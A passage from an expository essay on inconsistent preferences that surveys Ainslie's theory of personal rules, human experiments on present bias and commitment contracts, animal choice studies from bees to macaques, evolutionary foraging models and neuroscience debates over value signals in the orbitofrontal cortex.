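to her today, and waiting every time is worth

40 + 20 + 13.3 + 10 + 8 = 91.3.

Waiting is worth 10 less than not waiting if she counts only today's choice, but it is worth more over the whole series. She waits if she believes she will keep making the same choice she makes today.

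A personal rule can therefore hold without outside enforcement, because if she broke it she would lose the 12 points she expects to gain by waiting on the other four occasions. The rule depends on her believing this. If she expects to give in later whatever she does today, she has no reason to wait now, and taking the 50 confirms her expectation. If she is certain she will wait later whatever she does today, she also takes the 50, for a total of 101.3.

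A smoker with a rule against smoking would most like to make one exception today and keep the rule afterwards, but tomorrow she will want the same. Ainslie, in *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. An excuse such as "it's only because it's my birthday" lets her tell herself that the lapse doesn't count. *Willpower and Personal Rules*, by Bénabou and Tirole, models such rules formally and shows that self-control is limited by how far people distort their memories of past lapses or the reasons they give for them.

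For the rule to hold in the five-choice example, a lapse today (taking the 50) has to lower her chance of waiting on each later occasion by about 84 percentage points. If she looks ten choices ahead, 49 points are enough. Rules should therefore be easier to keep when the choice recurs often and has no known end, since on a final occasion she would have no later choices to protect.

Ainslie argues that the mechanism makes people compulsive, because a harmless exception can look like a dangerous precedent. It could also explain why a dieter who has eaten one biscuit finishes the packet, because once she stops trusting the rule, she gains little by keeping it for the rest of the evening.

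In *Précis of Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie (2005) contrasts his theory with the conventional picture of a governing faculty that discounts exponentially, works out the best sequence of choices and carries it out. Considering several choices together doesn't change the mind of such a maximiser, because if waiting is worth less to her in one choice, it is worth less in every similar choice. If she slips, she loses that day's reward but has no special reason to expect another slip.

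But a person with effective rules may look just like the planner from the outside. According to *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, an intention has to be stable to prevail for long, and stability requires transitivity, a common measure of value and indifference to context. On this view, meeting the standard conditions of rationality is a strategy by which some interests prevail over others, and people meet those conditions only as far as the strategy works.

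"Bargaining" is a loose word for this, because an earlier self can't punish a later one, and the selves never meet to make a joint choice as committee members do. The theory assumes only that a person knows she is inconsistent and treats her own behaviour as evidence of what she will do later. That makes it more plausible but also harder to test, since the experimenter has to know what the person predicts about herself.

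### Putting off tedious work

Many experiments on patience offer people money on different dates, which is a poor way to detect a preference reversal because someone who wants a treat today can buy it with her savings and still choose the larger, later payment. She can't use savings to get around unpleasant work, which she has to do on the assigned day.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, had students divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. The students chose once in advance and again on the first of the two dates, when some of the work was due immediately. On average, they assigned about 9% less work to that day in the second choice. In a companion experiment with money, the students showed very little inconsistency.

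Economists usually measure such reversals with a simplified model, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by a factor β. A person with a β below 1 is present-biased. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money, so people gave next week's work about a tenth less weight than today's, on top of any ordinary discounting.

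Students could also choose to make their advance choice more likely to be the one that counted. About 59% did so when it was free, but hardly any would pay even 25 cents for it. Some of those who chose it for free may not have cared either way. But students who were more present-biased about work were more likely to choose it, as we would expect if they foresaw their own reversals.

Experiments may understate present bias. Experimenters usually carry out only one decision, picked at random, so a student who assigns herself work today knows that she may not have to do it. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to be carried out.

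People may also put off work because their plans were too optimistic. A student who expects a free evening next week but turns out to be busy will revise her plan even if she isn't present-biased. Gibson and colleagues tested this by looking at how people responded to information about their own past choices. The responses ruled out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and fit with optimism. Optimism could also explain why few people want commitments, since an optimist doesn't think she needs one.

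### Savings accounts that clients can't open early

People who expect their preferences to reverse have a reason to give up options in advance, while a planner with a stable ranking has no such reason because she can ignore any option she doesn't want. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, looked for this difference among clients of a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 clients an account that paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one but, except in emergencies, allowed no withdrawals until the client reached a date or balance she had chosen. Of these, 202 (28%) opened one.

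Interviewers had earlier asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and between 200 in six months and 300 in seven. About 27.5% were more patient about the distant pair, as hyperbolic discounting predicts, but 19.8% were more patient about the near pair. Ashraf and colleagues attribute the second pattern mostly to noise. If noise is equally common in both directions, it could also explain most of the hyperbolic answers.

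Women who gave hyperbolic answers were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, though this result was only marginally significant. For men the difference was a negligible 4.6 points. People with the opposite pattern were no more or less likely than others to open one. Similar questions about rice and ice cream didn't predict who opened an account, which is odd if the account was a defence against temptation. The interviews recorded only what people said at one sitting, whereas Augenblick and colleagues observed people changing their allocations.

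After a year, balances in the group selected for the offer had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group, a gain of about 80% on their starting balances. Because the offer came with a personal visit, the bank also visited a third group and encouraged them to save in their existing accounts. The gain over that group was 288 pesos, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clients selected for the offer were also 5.6 percentage points more likely than the visited group to have increased their savings at all, and the evidence for this difference is stronger.

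Half of the new accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos. But 110 accounts reached the date their owners had chosen within the year, and the owners of 109 kept the money in. Some owners may have wanted to protect their savings from relatives rather than from their later selves.

### Smokers who stake their own money

A contract to stop smoking is a more direct test because it targets the person's own temptation. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank to offer such a contract to 781 smokers. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

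Only 83 of the smokers (11%) signed. They staked about 550 pesos on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and about two-thirds of them failed the test and lost their deposits. They may have overestimated their willpower, or they may have known the odds and thought the attempt worth the money. Those who failed had staked an average of 277 pesos, compared with 1,080 for those who passed.

Smokers who received the offer, whether or not they signed, were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely than a control group to pass a surprise test after a year. The range reflects different assumptions about the many people who didn't take the test. By then the bank had settled all the deposits, so nobody had money at stake.

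The contract probably didn't cause the whole difference. In the largest of the three rounds of recruitment, 11.5% of the 515 smokers who received the offer passed the surprise test, compared with 8.5% of the control group, counting everyone without a result as a smoker. Only nine of those who passed had signed. Even if none of the nine would have quit otherwise, they account for only 1.7 of the 3 points, and the rest comes from people who turned the contract down. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more feasible. The difference in this round could also be due to chance.

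The signers who were still not smoking after a year may have been following a personal rule of Ainslie's kind, but their craving for nicotine may also have faded. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.)

### Contracts to visit the gym more, or less

In both Philippine trials, signing up counts as a sign that people want to restrain their later selves. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, questioned this in an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. They offered both contracts that penalised people for going too rarely and contracts that penalised them for going too often. About half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Someone who fears she will skip the gym has no reason to want a contract to go less.

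Noise in how people value contracts, like that in repeated choices between gambles, can produce this result. Suppose a contract is worth −$5 to everyone, but people's estimates of its value vary around that figure with a standard deviation of $10. About 31% will then accept it by mistake, slightly more than the share who opened the savings account. Carrera and colleagues also found little relation between accepting a contract and measured time inconsistency, in contrast to the effort experiment.

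This makes take-up weaker evidence of inner conflict, but it doesn't undermine the measured effects on behaviour, since a contract can bind someone who signed it by mistake. *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, by Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, reports a trial at a large American company. Workers responded strongly to payments for using the gym, but the effect mostly faded after the payments ended. It lasted longer in the group whose members could then stake their own money on continuing.

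People who would benefit from a commitment may also fail to ask for one. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members with a monthly contract costing over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. Some may have paid extra on purpose, so that each visit would feel free. But many probably expected to go more often than they did, and someone who expects to go often sees no need for a penalty.

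The evidence on deadlines has also weakened. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported in 2002 that 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their own coursework, and that deadlines improved performance. Hyndman and Bisin (2025) repeated Ariely and Wertenbroch's second study in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"* and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on all three measures of performance. Evenly spaced deadlines, which the experimenters imposed to reduce procrastination, were not noticeably better than the alternatives.

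## Animal choices and evolutionary models of them

Animals can't describe their conflicting wants, so biologists build the conflict into the options. They put the better food deeper inside a flower, farther from safety or under a light, and record what the animal takes. Some species choose inconsistently in these experiments and others rarely do. Inconsistent choices aren't necessarily bad for the animal, because under some conditions the forager that gains the most food is one that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

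### Bees, jays and slime moulds

The biologist Sharoni Shafir gave 15 honey bees choices between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they supplied (*Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, 1994). Three bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. Fixed utilities could explain the other 12 bees' choices, but so could a rule of comparing flowers one attribute at a time, which produces such cycles only with some sets of options. So the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 bees valued each flower separately.

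Thomas Waite reported a more uniform pattern in 2001 among gray jays, Canadian forest birds that collect food and hide it in trees. He put raisins inside two wire-mesh tubes, on the assumption that a jay feels less safe the farther in it has to go. Each of 12 wild jays made 50 choices between each pair of these options:

- a: one raisin, 28 cm into the tube
- b: two raisins, 42 cm in
- c: three raisins, 56 cm in

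| Pair | Average share choosing the nearer option | Range across birds |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 71% | 56% to 86% |
| b or c | 82% | 72% to 100% |
| a or c | 48% | 32% to 60% |

All 12 birds chose a over b and b over c more than half the time. If each option had a fixed value, they should have favoured a over c even more strongly, but none did.

Whether the jays' preferences were circular is less clear. Only five birds chose c over a more than half the time, and none of those majorities was significant after Waite corrected for testing 12 birds. Eight birds violated the triangle inequality, which should hold for any steady mixture of transitive rankings, but chance could explain most of these violations. The bird with the clearest violation chose b over c all 50 times and a over b 39 times. The inequality implies that it should have chosen a over c about 39 times or more, but it did so only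 24 times.

Waite suggested a simple rule that could produce this pattern. A jay may take the safer option unless the other offers a lot more food, so one extra raisin isn't worth going farther in, but two may be. This resembles Tversky's semiorder, except that the jays probably noticed the extra raisin and gave it little weight.

Even an organism without a brain can choose inconsistently. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that spreads out in search of food and avoids light. The review *Thoughts from the forest floor* reports that it consistently picks the better of two foods when they differ in only one attribute, such as calories or brightness. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman gave it foods that differed in both quality and exposure to light. Its choices between pairs were transitive, but adding a third food could change its preference between the other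 two. In one comparison, it went about equally often to a medium-quality food in the dark and a richer food in the light. When a poor food in the dark was also available, it chose the medium food more than three times as often as the rich one. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes this effect in slime moulds that the researchers had starved.

The way a slime mould grows may explain some of this. It connects itself to food with tubes, which form quickly and tend to stay in place even when conditions change. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* argues that the strong feedback this creates makes the mould's choices depend on the number of options. Even when several foods are identical, the mould usually ends up on only one, so a small early lead can determine which food it chooses.

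Adding an option changed the choices of rufous hummingbirds too. Bateson (2002) describes an experiment in which the birds chose between artificial flowers whose nectar varied by different amounts. All four birds tested with both two and three kinds of flower chose the moderately variable kind more often when there were three. This violates regularity, though four birds are a small sample.

### Monkeys, mice and fish

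Mice did much better in an experiment reported in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* (Rivalan, Winter and Nachev, 2017). Fifteen mice could drink from four dispensers in their home cage. The dispensers differed either in how much water they gave or in how often they gave any. The mice's choices were transitive, and adding a worse dispenser didn't change their preferences between the better ones.

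However, these mice had no conflict to resolve, because more water and a higher chance of water are both better. Rivalan and colleagues note that, with one exception, earlier experiments had found violations only when options differed in more than one way. They suggest that this is because animals perceive differences proportionally, so two extra peanuts are more noticeable in a bowl of five than in a bowl of 15. That can't be the whole explanation, because a utility function with diminishing returns to peanuts can still give a transitive ranking. Tversky's theorem implies that a cycle requires something more, such as a rule that doesn't treat one large difference the same as two small ones.

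*Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which four macaques chose between gambles that differed in both the amount of fruit juice and the chance of getting it, so they had to trade one against the other. To test continuity, the experimenters took three amounts of juice and offered the middle one against a lottery between the largest and the smallest. As they raised the chance of the largest amount, each monkey went from mostly choosing the middle amount to mostly choosing the lottery. At some point in between, it chose each half the time, as continuity requires. The same thing happened when the experimenters replaced the fixed amounts with gambles.

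A monkey that gave absolute priority to the largest possible prize would have chosen the lottery however small the chance of winning. The experiment rules out such a priority over the range of chances the researchers tested, but not for chances too small for a monkey to notice. The monkeys had trained for months, and the researchers began collecting data only once the monkeys' preferences seemed stable. The results show that monkeys can learn to make orderly trade-offs, but provide less evidence about how they choose among unfamiliar options.

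Bateson (2002) trained starlings to choose between a fixed number of food pellets and two variable rewards. Overall, their choices satisfied transitivity and regularity, but they preferred their favourite over their second favourite more strongly when all three options were available than when only those two were.

Female convict cichlids, which are small tropical fish, face a conflict when they choose a mate. A large male protects the young better but is also more aggressive and more likely to eat them. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, Dechaume-Moncharmont, Freychet and colleagues (2013) showed each of 40 females three males of different sizes, two at a time, and measured how long she spent beside each male. The preferences of 36 females (90%) were transitive, compared with the 75% expected if females chose at random, and the difference is unlikely to be due to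 chance. Each female saw each pair only once, so a single unreliable choice could create a cycle or hide one.

A rule that the female prefers the male closest to 1.3 times her own length correctly predicted 78% of the choices between two males, and most females didn't simply prefer the largest male. A female who follows this rule always ranks males transitively and doesn't need to weigh protection against danger each time. In established pairs, the male is also about 1.3 times as long as the female. Natural selection may have given the fish a preferred size that already balances protection against danger.

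Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, consider violations of transitivity relatively scarce, but they warn that an animal may choose two options equally often because it likes them equally or because the test isn't measuring its preference. In one of their examples, mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests visited both drinks equally often in a T-shaped maze and hardly drank either. The small-improvement test might help distinguish these explanations. If the jays had no preference between one raisin and three because they valued the two options equally, adding one more raisin to the farther tube should have made them prefer that tube.

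### Two experiments on the same worm

Two studies of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons, seem to reach opposite conclusions. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, put chemicals that attract them near the edges, and counted how many worms went to each. They tested every pair among 28 options, made up of seven chemicals at various strengths and one blank.

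The worms were mostly consistent. In more than 85% of pairs, they preferred the chemical that attracted them more strongly when tested on its own. The data were clear enough to classify 243 sets of three chemicals, and only 3% of them formed a full cycle. But one cycle appeared reliably in repeated tests. Worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. When the experimenters retested the few worms that had gone to trimethylthiazole instead of diacetyl, most of them went to diacetyl. So the cycle wasn't caused by different worms having different rankings, as in the voting paradox.

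The cycle seems to come from the worms' sense of smell. With a moderate amount of diacetyl in the air, trimethylthiazole repelled worms instead of attracting them, but trimethylthiazole in the air didn't affect their attraction to diacetyl. A defender of the utility model could count trimethylthiazole alone and trimethylthiazole mixed with diacetyl as different options. This redescription is more reasonable than most, because Iwanir and colleagues measured the effect separately instead of inferring it from the cycle.

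The same interference produced a menu effect. When the third option was a blank, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. Replacing the blank with trimethylthiazole reversed this ratio, although only about 10% of worms went to trimethylthiazole.

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, ran a budget experiment instead. One of them, James Andreoni, had used the same method to study human generosity. The team held each worm at the boundary between two streams of edible bacteria, one of which helps worms grow faster. A worm eats by pumping its throat and can pump in only one stream at a time, so pumps take the place of money. Diluting a food raises its price, because the worm needs more pumps to swallow the same amount.

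The worms generally preferred the more nutritious food, but switched to the other when the better food was dilute enough. Across seven combinations of food concentrations, their average choices never violated the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). However, random choices would also have satisfied it 87% of the time.

Katzen and colleagues therefore predicted how worms would choose from a harder set of 11 budgets, on which random choices satisfy GARP only 6% of the time. They fitted a curve to the share of pumps that worms spent on the better food at each price ratio, and the predicted choices satisfied GARP. But on this curve, the share depends only on the price ratio and rises as the better food's relative price falls. With two goods, any such rule satisfies GARP, as it did for people who divided lives between soldiers and civilians, so the second test adds little evidence.

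The two studies are compatible because their designs could detect different things. In the odour experiment, the chemicals changed from one choice to the next, so one smell could alter another in some pairs but not others. The feeding experiment always offered the same two foods and changed only their densities. It also couldn't have found a cycle of preferences among three foods. Each worm faced just one budget, so the results describe a group's average and don't show that any individual worm was consistent. Other work on odours fits this explanation. Katzen and colleagues report that adding a third odour usually doesn't change worms' preferences between two others, but that there are many exceptions. *Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization* looks for the cause in how the worm's nervous system processes smells.

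Worms can make orderly trade-offs without complicated calculations. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* reports that worms value food less when it is hard to eat, much as economic models predict. It suggests that this happens because they leave patches of easy and difficult food at different rates. A worm that leaves difficult food sooner will spend more time on easy food without ever comparing the two.

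### Why ant colonies can be more consistent than ants

The biologists Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt compared single *Temnothorax* ants with whole colonies in 2011. These ants live in small cavities and prefer dark nests with narrow entrances. The experimenters made these preferences conflict by offering one darker nest and another with a narrower entrance. They then added a decoy nest that was clearly worse than one of the nests but not the other. The decoy changed the preferences of single ants but not those of colonies.

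This is surprising, because the voting paradox can make a group less consistent than its members. But most ants in a colony don't rank the nests. A scout typically visits only one, and she is quicker to lead other ants there if it is good. A decoy she has never seen can't change her assessment. The colony can choose between nests by how quickly ants gather at each one, which is much like scoring each nest separately. An ant choosing alone has to visit several nests herself, so she has more opportunity to compare them.

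Colonies would lose some of this advantage if early arrivals had a large effect on later ones, as they do in slime moulds. But an ant recruits by leading one nestmate at a time, which is slow and provides only weak feedback. According to *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, this helps explain why ants' preferences stay stable when the number of nests increases.

### Hunger and other changes of state

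Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) objected to many animal experiments on the grounds that choices need to be consistent only if the chooser's state stays the same. Someone may prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Nobody would call this intransitive, because she was hungry only when she made the first choice.

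Experimenters can describe the options to people, but animals usually have to learn about them by trying them repeatedly. If the options are food, different sets of options can leave the animals with different amounts of energy. For example, a starling might follow a fixed rule of taking a small, quick meal when it is hungry and a larger, slower one when it isn't. If training with a poor third option leaves it hungrier, it will choose the quick meal more often. The third option then seems to have changed the starling's preference between the other two, although its rule hasn't changed.

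In experiments with starlings, Schuck-Paim and colleagues found that adding a poor option affected the birds' choices when it also changed their state. The effect disappeared when there was no difference in state.

The objection is weaker for the gray jays. They carried the raisins away to store, so their hunger probably changed less than if they had eaten them. Waite also varied the order of the three pairs across birds, so a steady change over the day can't explain the average result. But a jay that has already stored a lot of food may have less reason to go far into a tube, and some pairs supplied more raisins per visit than others.

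Researchers can't easily avoid this problem, because they need many choices from one animal to know whether it is consistent, but each reward can change its state. Katzen and colleagues let each worm feed for only 12 minutes on a single budget, which limited the effects of feeding but left them unable to test individual worms for consistency. Giving very small rewards, or food that the animal stores, partly solves the problem.

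Hunger can also affect how consistent an animal's choices are at any one time. In *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, monkeys chose between pairs of foods when they were hungry and when they were full. When one monkey, Ada, was full, her choices showed several cycles, and she sometimes reversed her choice when she saw the same pair again. Perhaps a full monkey cares less about which food it gets, so its choices are noisier. If so, cycles in a full monkey are better evidence of indifference than of conflict.

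Researchers could explain almost any inconsistency if they were free to propose a change of state after seeing the results, just as they could by adding new features to an outcome. Schuck-Paim and colleagues' explanation is useful because it can be tested. If it is correct, removing the difference in state should remove the inconsistency.

### How a forager can gain by choosing in circles

*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that an animal can violate transitivity while maximising its rate of food gain, even if its state stays constant. This can happen because the options it sees now affect what it can expect to find when it has finished eating. A food it leaves may disappear, or a better one may return.

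In a simplified version with made-up numbers, an animal normally gathers one unit of energy per minute and has come across two of the three foods below. The net gain from a food is its energy minus what the animal could have gathered elsewhere while eating it.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Net gain | If the animal leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 10 | Has a 50% chance of lasting each minute |
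| B | 9 | 2 | 7 | Disappears immediately |
| C | 9 | 1 | 8 | Has a 50% chance of lasting each minute |

The animal should consider both the food it eats first and the chance that the other will still be there afterwards. For example, if it eats B first when A is also present, it gains 7 from B. Two minutes later there is a 25% chance that A is left, which is worth another 2.5 on average.

| Foods present | Expected gain from each first choice | Better first choice |
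|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 10; B: 7 + ¼ × 10 = 9.5 | A |
| B and C | B: 7 + ¼ × 8 = 9; C: 8 | B |
| A and C | A: 10 + ¼ × 8 = 12; C: 8 + ½ × 10 = 13 | C |

The best choices therefore form a cycle. C is worth eating before A because it takes only a minute, which leaves a good chance of getting A as well. But this advantage doesn't help when the other option is B, because B will be gone after a minute anyway.

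The best choice also depends on which other options are present. When only B and C are present, the animal should start with B. When A is present too, starting with C is worth 13, compared with 12 for A and about 11.2 for B. Adding A therefore makes the animal switch from B to C, which violates regularity. University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* compares this to a developer who renovates one house at a time. A third house on the market can change which of the other two is the better buy, because the houses take different amounts of time to renovate.

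This animal ranks its plans consistently. "Eat C, then A if it is still there" is worth 13 in every comparison, and a plan worth 13 always beats one worth 12. The cycle appears only if an observer records the first food and ignores what the animal can expect afterwards. An experiment could test this explanation by teaching the animal that any food it leaves always disappears. The animal should then rank the foods by net gain, with A first, C second and B third, and the cycle should vanish. If the cycle persists, the animal may be following a rule that worked in its natural environment, or the explanation may be wrong.

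In 2007, Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer also obtained intransitive choices from a different model, in which an animal has to avoid both starvation and predators. The animal can more safely take a small meal now if a rich but dangerous feeding place will still be available later, because it can go there if its reserves run low. The value of the small meal therefore depends on which other options are available.

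Waite considered a related explanation for his jays' choices, based on a model Houston published in 1997. In this model, a bird repeatedly chooses between the same two options and sometimes takes the worse one by mistake. A quick option lets it choose again sooner, but how much the saved time is worth depends on the pair. With numbers that roughly matched the order of the raisin options, the model violated strong stochastic transitivity when mistakes were fairly common, and weak stochastic transitivity when they were more common still. Waite didn't claim that the jays' choices were the best available. The model shows only that we can't safely assume that values are fixed, even for an animal that natural selection has shaped to forage well.

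### Consistent preferences and reproductive success

Rivalan and colleagues distinguish economic rationality (making consistent choices that maximise some utility) from biological rationality (behaving so as to maximise reproductive success). An animal can have either without the other. A bird that always preferred red berries to blue ones would be economically rational even if the red ones were poisonous. The forager that eats A before B, B before C and C before A is biologically rational, although no utility function for single foods describes its choices.

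Natural selection acts on the results of an animal's behaviour over its whole life. In a simple model, each strategy leads to an expected number of descendants, so strategies can be ranked consistently. But a strategy specifies what to do in every state and with every set of options, so a consistent ranking of strategies doesn't imply a consistent ranking of foods. Even the ranking of strategies can break down when an animal's success depends on what others do. Male side-blotched lizards, for instance, have three mating strategies, each of which does well against one of the others and badly against the third.

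An experiment that finds transitive preferences doesn't show that an animal is maximising reproductive success. To show that, researchers need an independent measure of what is good for the animal. The worm experiment had one, because worms grow faster on the food they preferred. The cichlid experiment didn't measure whether females had more surviving young with the males they preferred.

An adaptive explanation of one cycle does not mean that every cycle is adaptive. *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* proposes two families of Darwinian explanation. In the first, natural selection causes inconsistency only indirectly. A jay's rule of going farther only for a lot more food might be an example. The rule is quick and may usually work well, even if it leads to inconsistent choices when an experimenter spaces the raisins in a particular way. In the forager model, by contrast, an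 animal would eat less if it made its choices transitive. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how much food or safety an animal loses by being inconsistent in its natural environment.

### Brains made of opposed parts

Adi Livnat and Nicholas Pippenger showed mathematically in 2006 that the best decision system for a brain with limited computing power can consist of parts with opposed goals. One part might work to get the animal out to feed, for example, while another works to keep it hidden. A single calculation of the best thing to do would seem less wasteful, especially since natural selection acts only on the success of the whole animal, but it is not always the best system within those limits.

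In a made-up example, much simpler than their analysis, an animal has to choose one of five places to feed, and its chance of leaving descendants depends on the sum of food and safety.

| Place | Food | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A brain that could add the two numbers would choose place 3. Suppose instead that the brain can only detect which place has the least food and which is least safe. Two parts of it take turns, one rejecting the place with the least food and the other rejecting the least safe place, until one place is left. They reject places 5, 1, 4 and 2, in that order, so the animal also goes to place 3.

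Each part does worse by its own standard than it would if it alone controlled the animal. With only the food part in control, the animal would have gone to place 1 and found 10 units of food instead of 7. But its total would have been 10 instead of 14, so the animal does better with both parts than with either alone.

The method also makes mistakes that a utility maximiser wouldn't. If only places 1 and 2 are available and the food part goes first, the food part rejects place 2 and the animal ends up at place 1, which is worse overall. If place 3 is added, the food part rejects place 3, the safety part rejects place 1, and the animal goes to place 2. Place 2 benefits from becoming the middle option, as the middle television did in Simonson's experiment. An animal may have to accept some errors like this because avoiding them would take more computation than its brain can do.

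Unlike Ainslie's theory of competing interests, Livnat and Pippenger's result doesn't require the value of rewards to change over time. The result depends on the brain's computing power being limited, because with unlimited power a single calculation could always do at least as well. Their analysis shows that conflict can be part of the best available design, but not that any particular animal's brain has such a design.

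## Brain recordings and the search for a common currency

A brain might consist of opposed parts, or it might put every want on one scale and pick whatever scores highest. Neuroscientists call such a scale a common currency. *Representations of Value in the Brain* gives the usual reason for expecting one: consistent choices require a single scale of value, and the nervous system produces the choices, so the scale should be in the nervous system. But consistent choices don't require a single scale. A simple rule, such as the cichlids' preference for a certain body length, can also produce them, so recordings are needed to test whether brains contain a common currency.

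### An exchange rate between juices

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published in 2006. They let monkeys choose between two juices in varying amounts while recording from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes.

Experimenters can use a monkey's choices to measure how much it values one juice relative to another. If it chooses each option half the time when offered one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, one drop of A is worth three of B to the monkey. The experimenters can then express the value of every offer in drops of B and check whether a neuron's firing tracks that value.

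| Offer | Usual choice | Value of the B on offer | Value of the juice chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 2 | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 6 | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 3 of B | A | 3 | 6 |

Some cells tracked the value of one particular juice on offer. Others tracked the value of whichever juice the monkey chose, and a third group signalled only which juice it chose. A chosen-value cell would fire about equally for the last two offers in the table, although the monkey gets six drops of B for one and two drops of A for the other, so neither taste nor volume explains the firing. The firing also didn't depend on which side each juice was on or how the monkey moved to get it.

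In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found the same three groups of cells in mice, but the mouse cells represented options by location, so the code was less abstract than in monkeys.

If these cells track what a juice is worth to the animal, their firing should change as the animal gets tired of it. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, tested this by having monkeys choose between bundles that each contained two rewards. Judging by their choices, some rewards lost more value than others as the monkeys consumed more. Responses in the orbitofrontal cortex changed in line with these shifts in value.

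In humans, most of the evidence comes from brain scans. Walasek and Brown accept that activity in the striatum and in a region around the ventromedial prefrontal and orbitofrontal cortex reflects how much people value money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and natural scenes. When people traded money against food or the sight of attractive faces, activity in part of this region tracked the exchange rate. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher argued in a 2012 review that the brain uses a common currency for choice. But a scanner averages activity over many neurons, so two rewards can activate the same spot without activating any of the same cells.

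### Hayden and Niv's objections

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that none of this shows that brains normally choose by comparing the values of options. By value they mean a number that belongs to an option regardless of what else is on offer, and that can be compared across all kinds of goods. They accept that a brain can compute such numbers when it needs to, but doubt that it usually does.

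Their main worry is that researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value. For example, a valuable option attracts attention and makes an animal move more vigorously. A neuron might also respond to the identity of each juice. With only three juices in an experiment, some of these neurons will happen to fire most for the best juice and least for the worst. Others will show the reverse, and many will show no order at all. Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex look much like this, since some neurons fire more as value rises, some fire less, and most don't follow value.

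A signal can correlate with value without measuring it, as happens when a bee swarm chooses a nest site. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four, and badly. She then advertises her site to other bees, competing for followers with scouts from other sites. A recording of the advertising would correlate with the quality of the sites, although no bee had worked out how good any site was.

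Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If a cell represents value, its response to two offers of 0.05 ml of juice, presented together for the first time, should match its response to a single offer of 0.10 ml. There would be no reason to expect this match if the cell encoded the identity of the offer. They knew of no experiment that had run this test. A cell that tracked the volume of juice would also pass, so a better version would combine different juices, using the rate at which the monkey trades one for another. Failing that version still wouldn't rule out a utility function, because two goods can be worth more or less together than the sum of their separate values.

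Brain data also can't correct a mistaken reading of behaviour. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Kalenscher and colleagues scanned 30 people to find out what was distinctive about the brains of those with intransitive preferences, and classed 18 of them as intransitive. In a 2015 commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter reanalysed the data, classed only seven as intransitive and left another nine unclassified. If the original classification was wrong, the brain activity linked to it may have had little to do with intransitivity.

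### Firing rates that depend on the menu

If a cell represents an option's value, its firing shouldn't depend on the alternatives. But in 1999, Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found that neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex responded more strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse than when it was better. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported in 2008 that value signals stayed the same when the alternatives changed, but according to Hayden and Niv, most studies have found that these signals depend on the alternatives.

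Hayden and Niv think the simplest explanation is that the cells represent a preference between the available options. If so, their firing reflects the result of a comparison and can't be the value that went into it.

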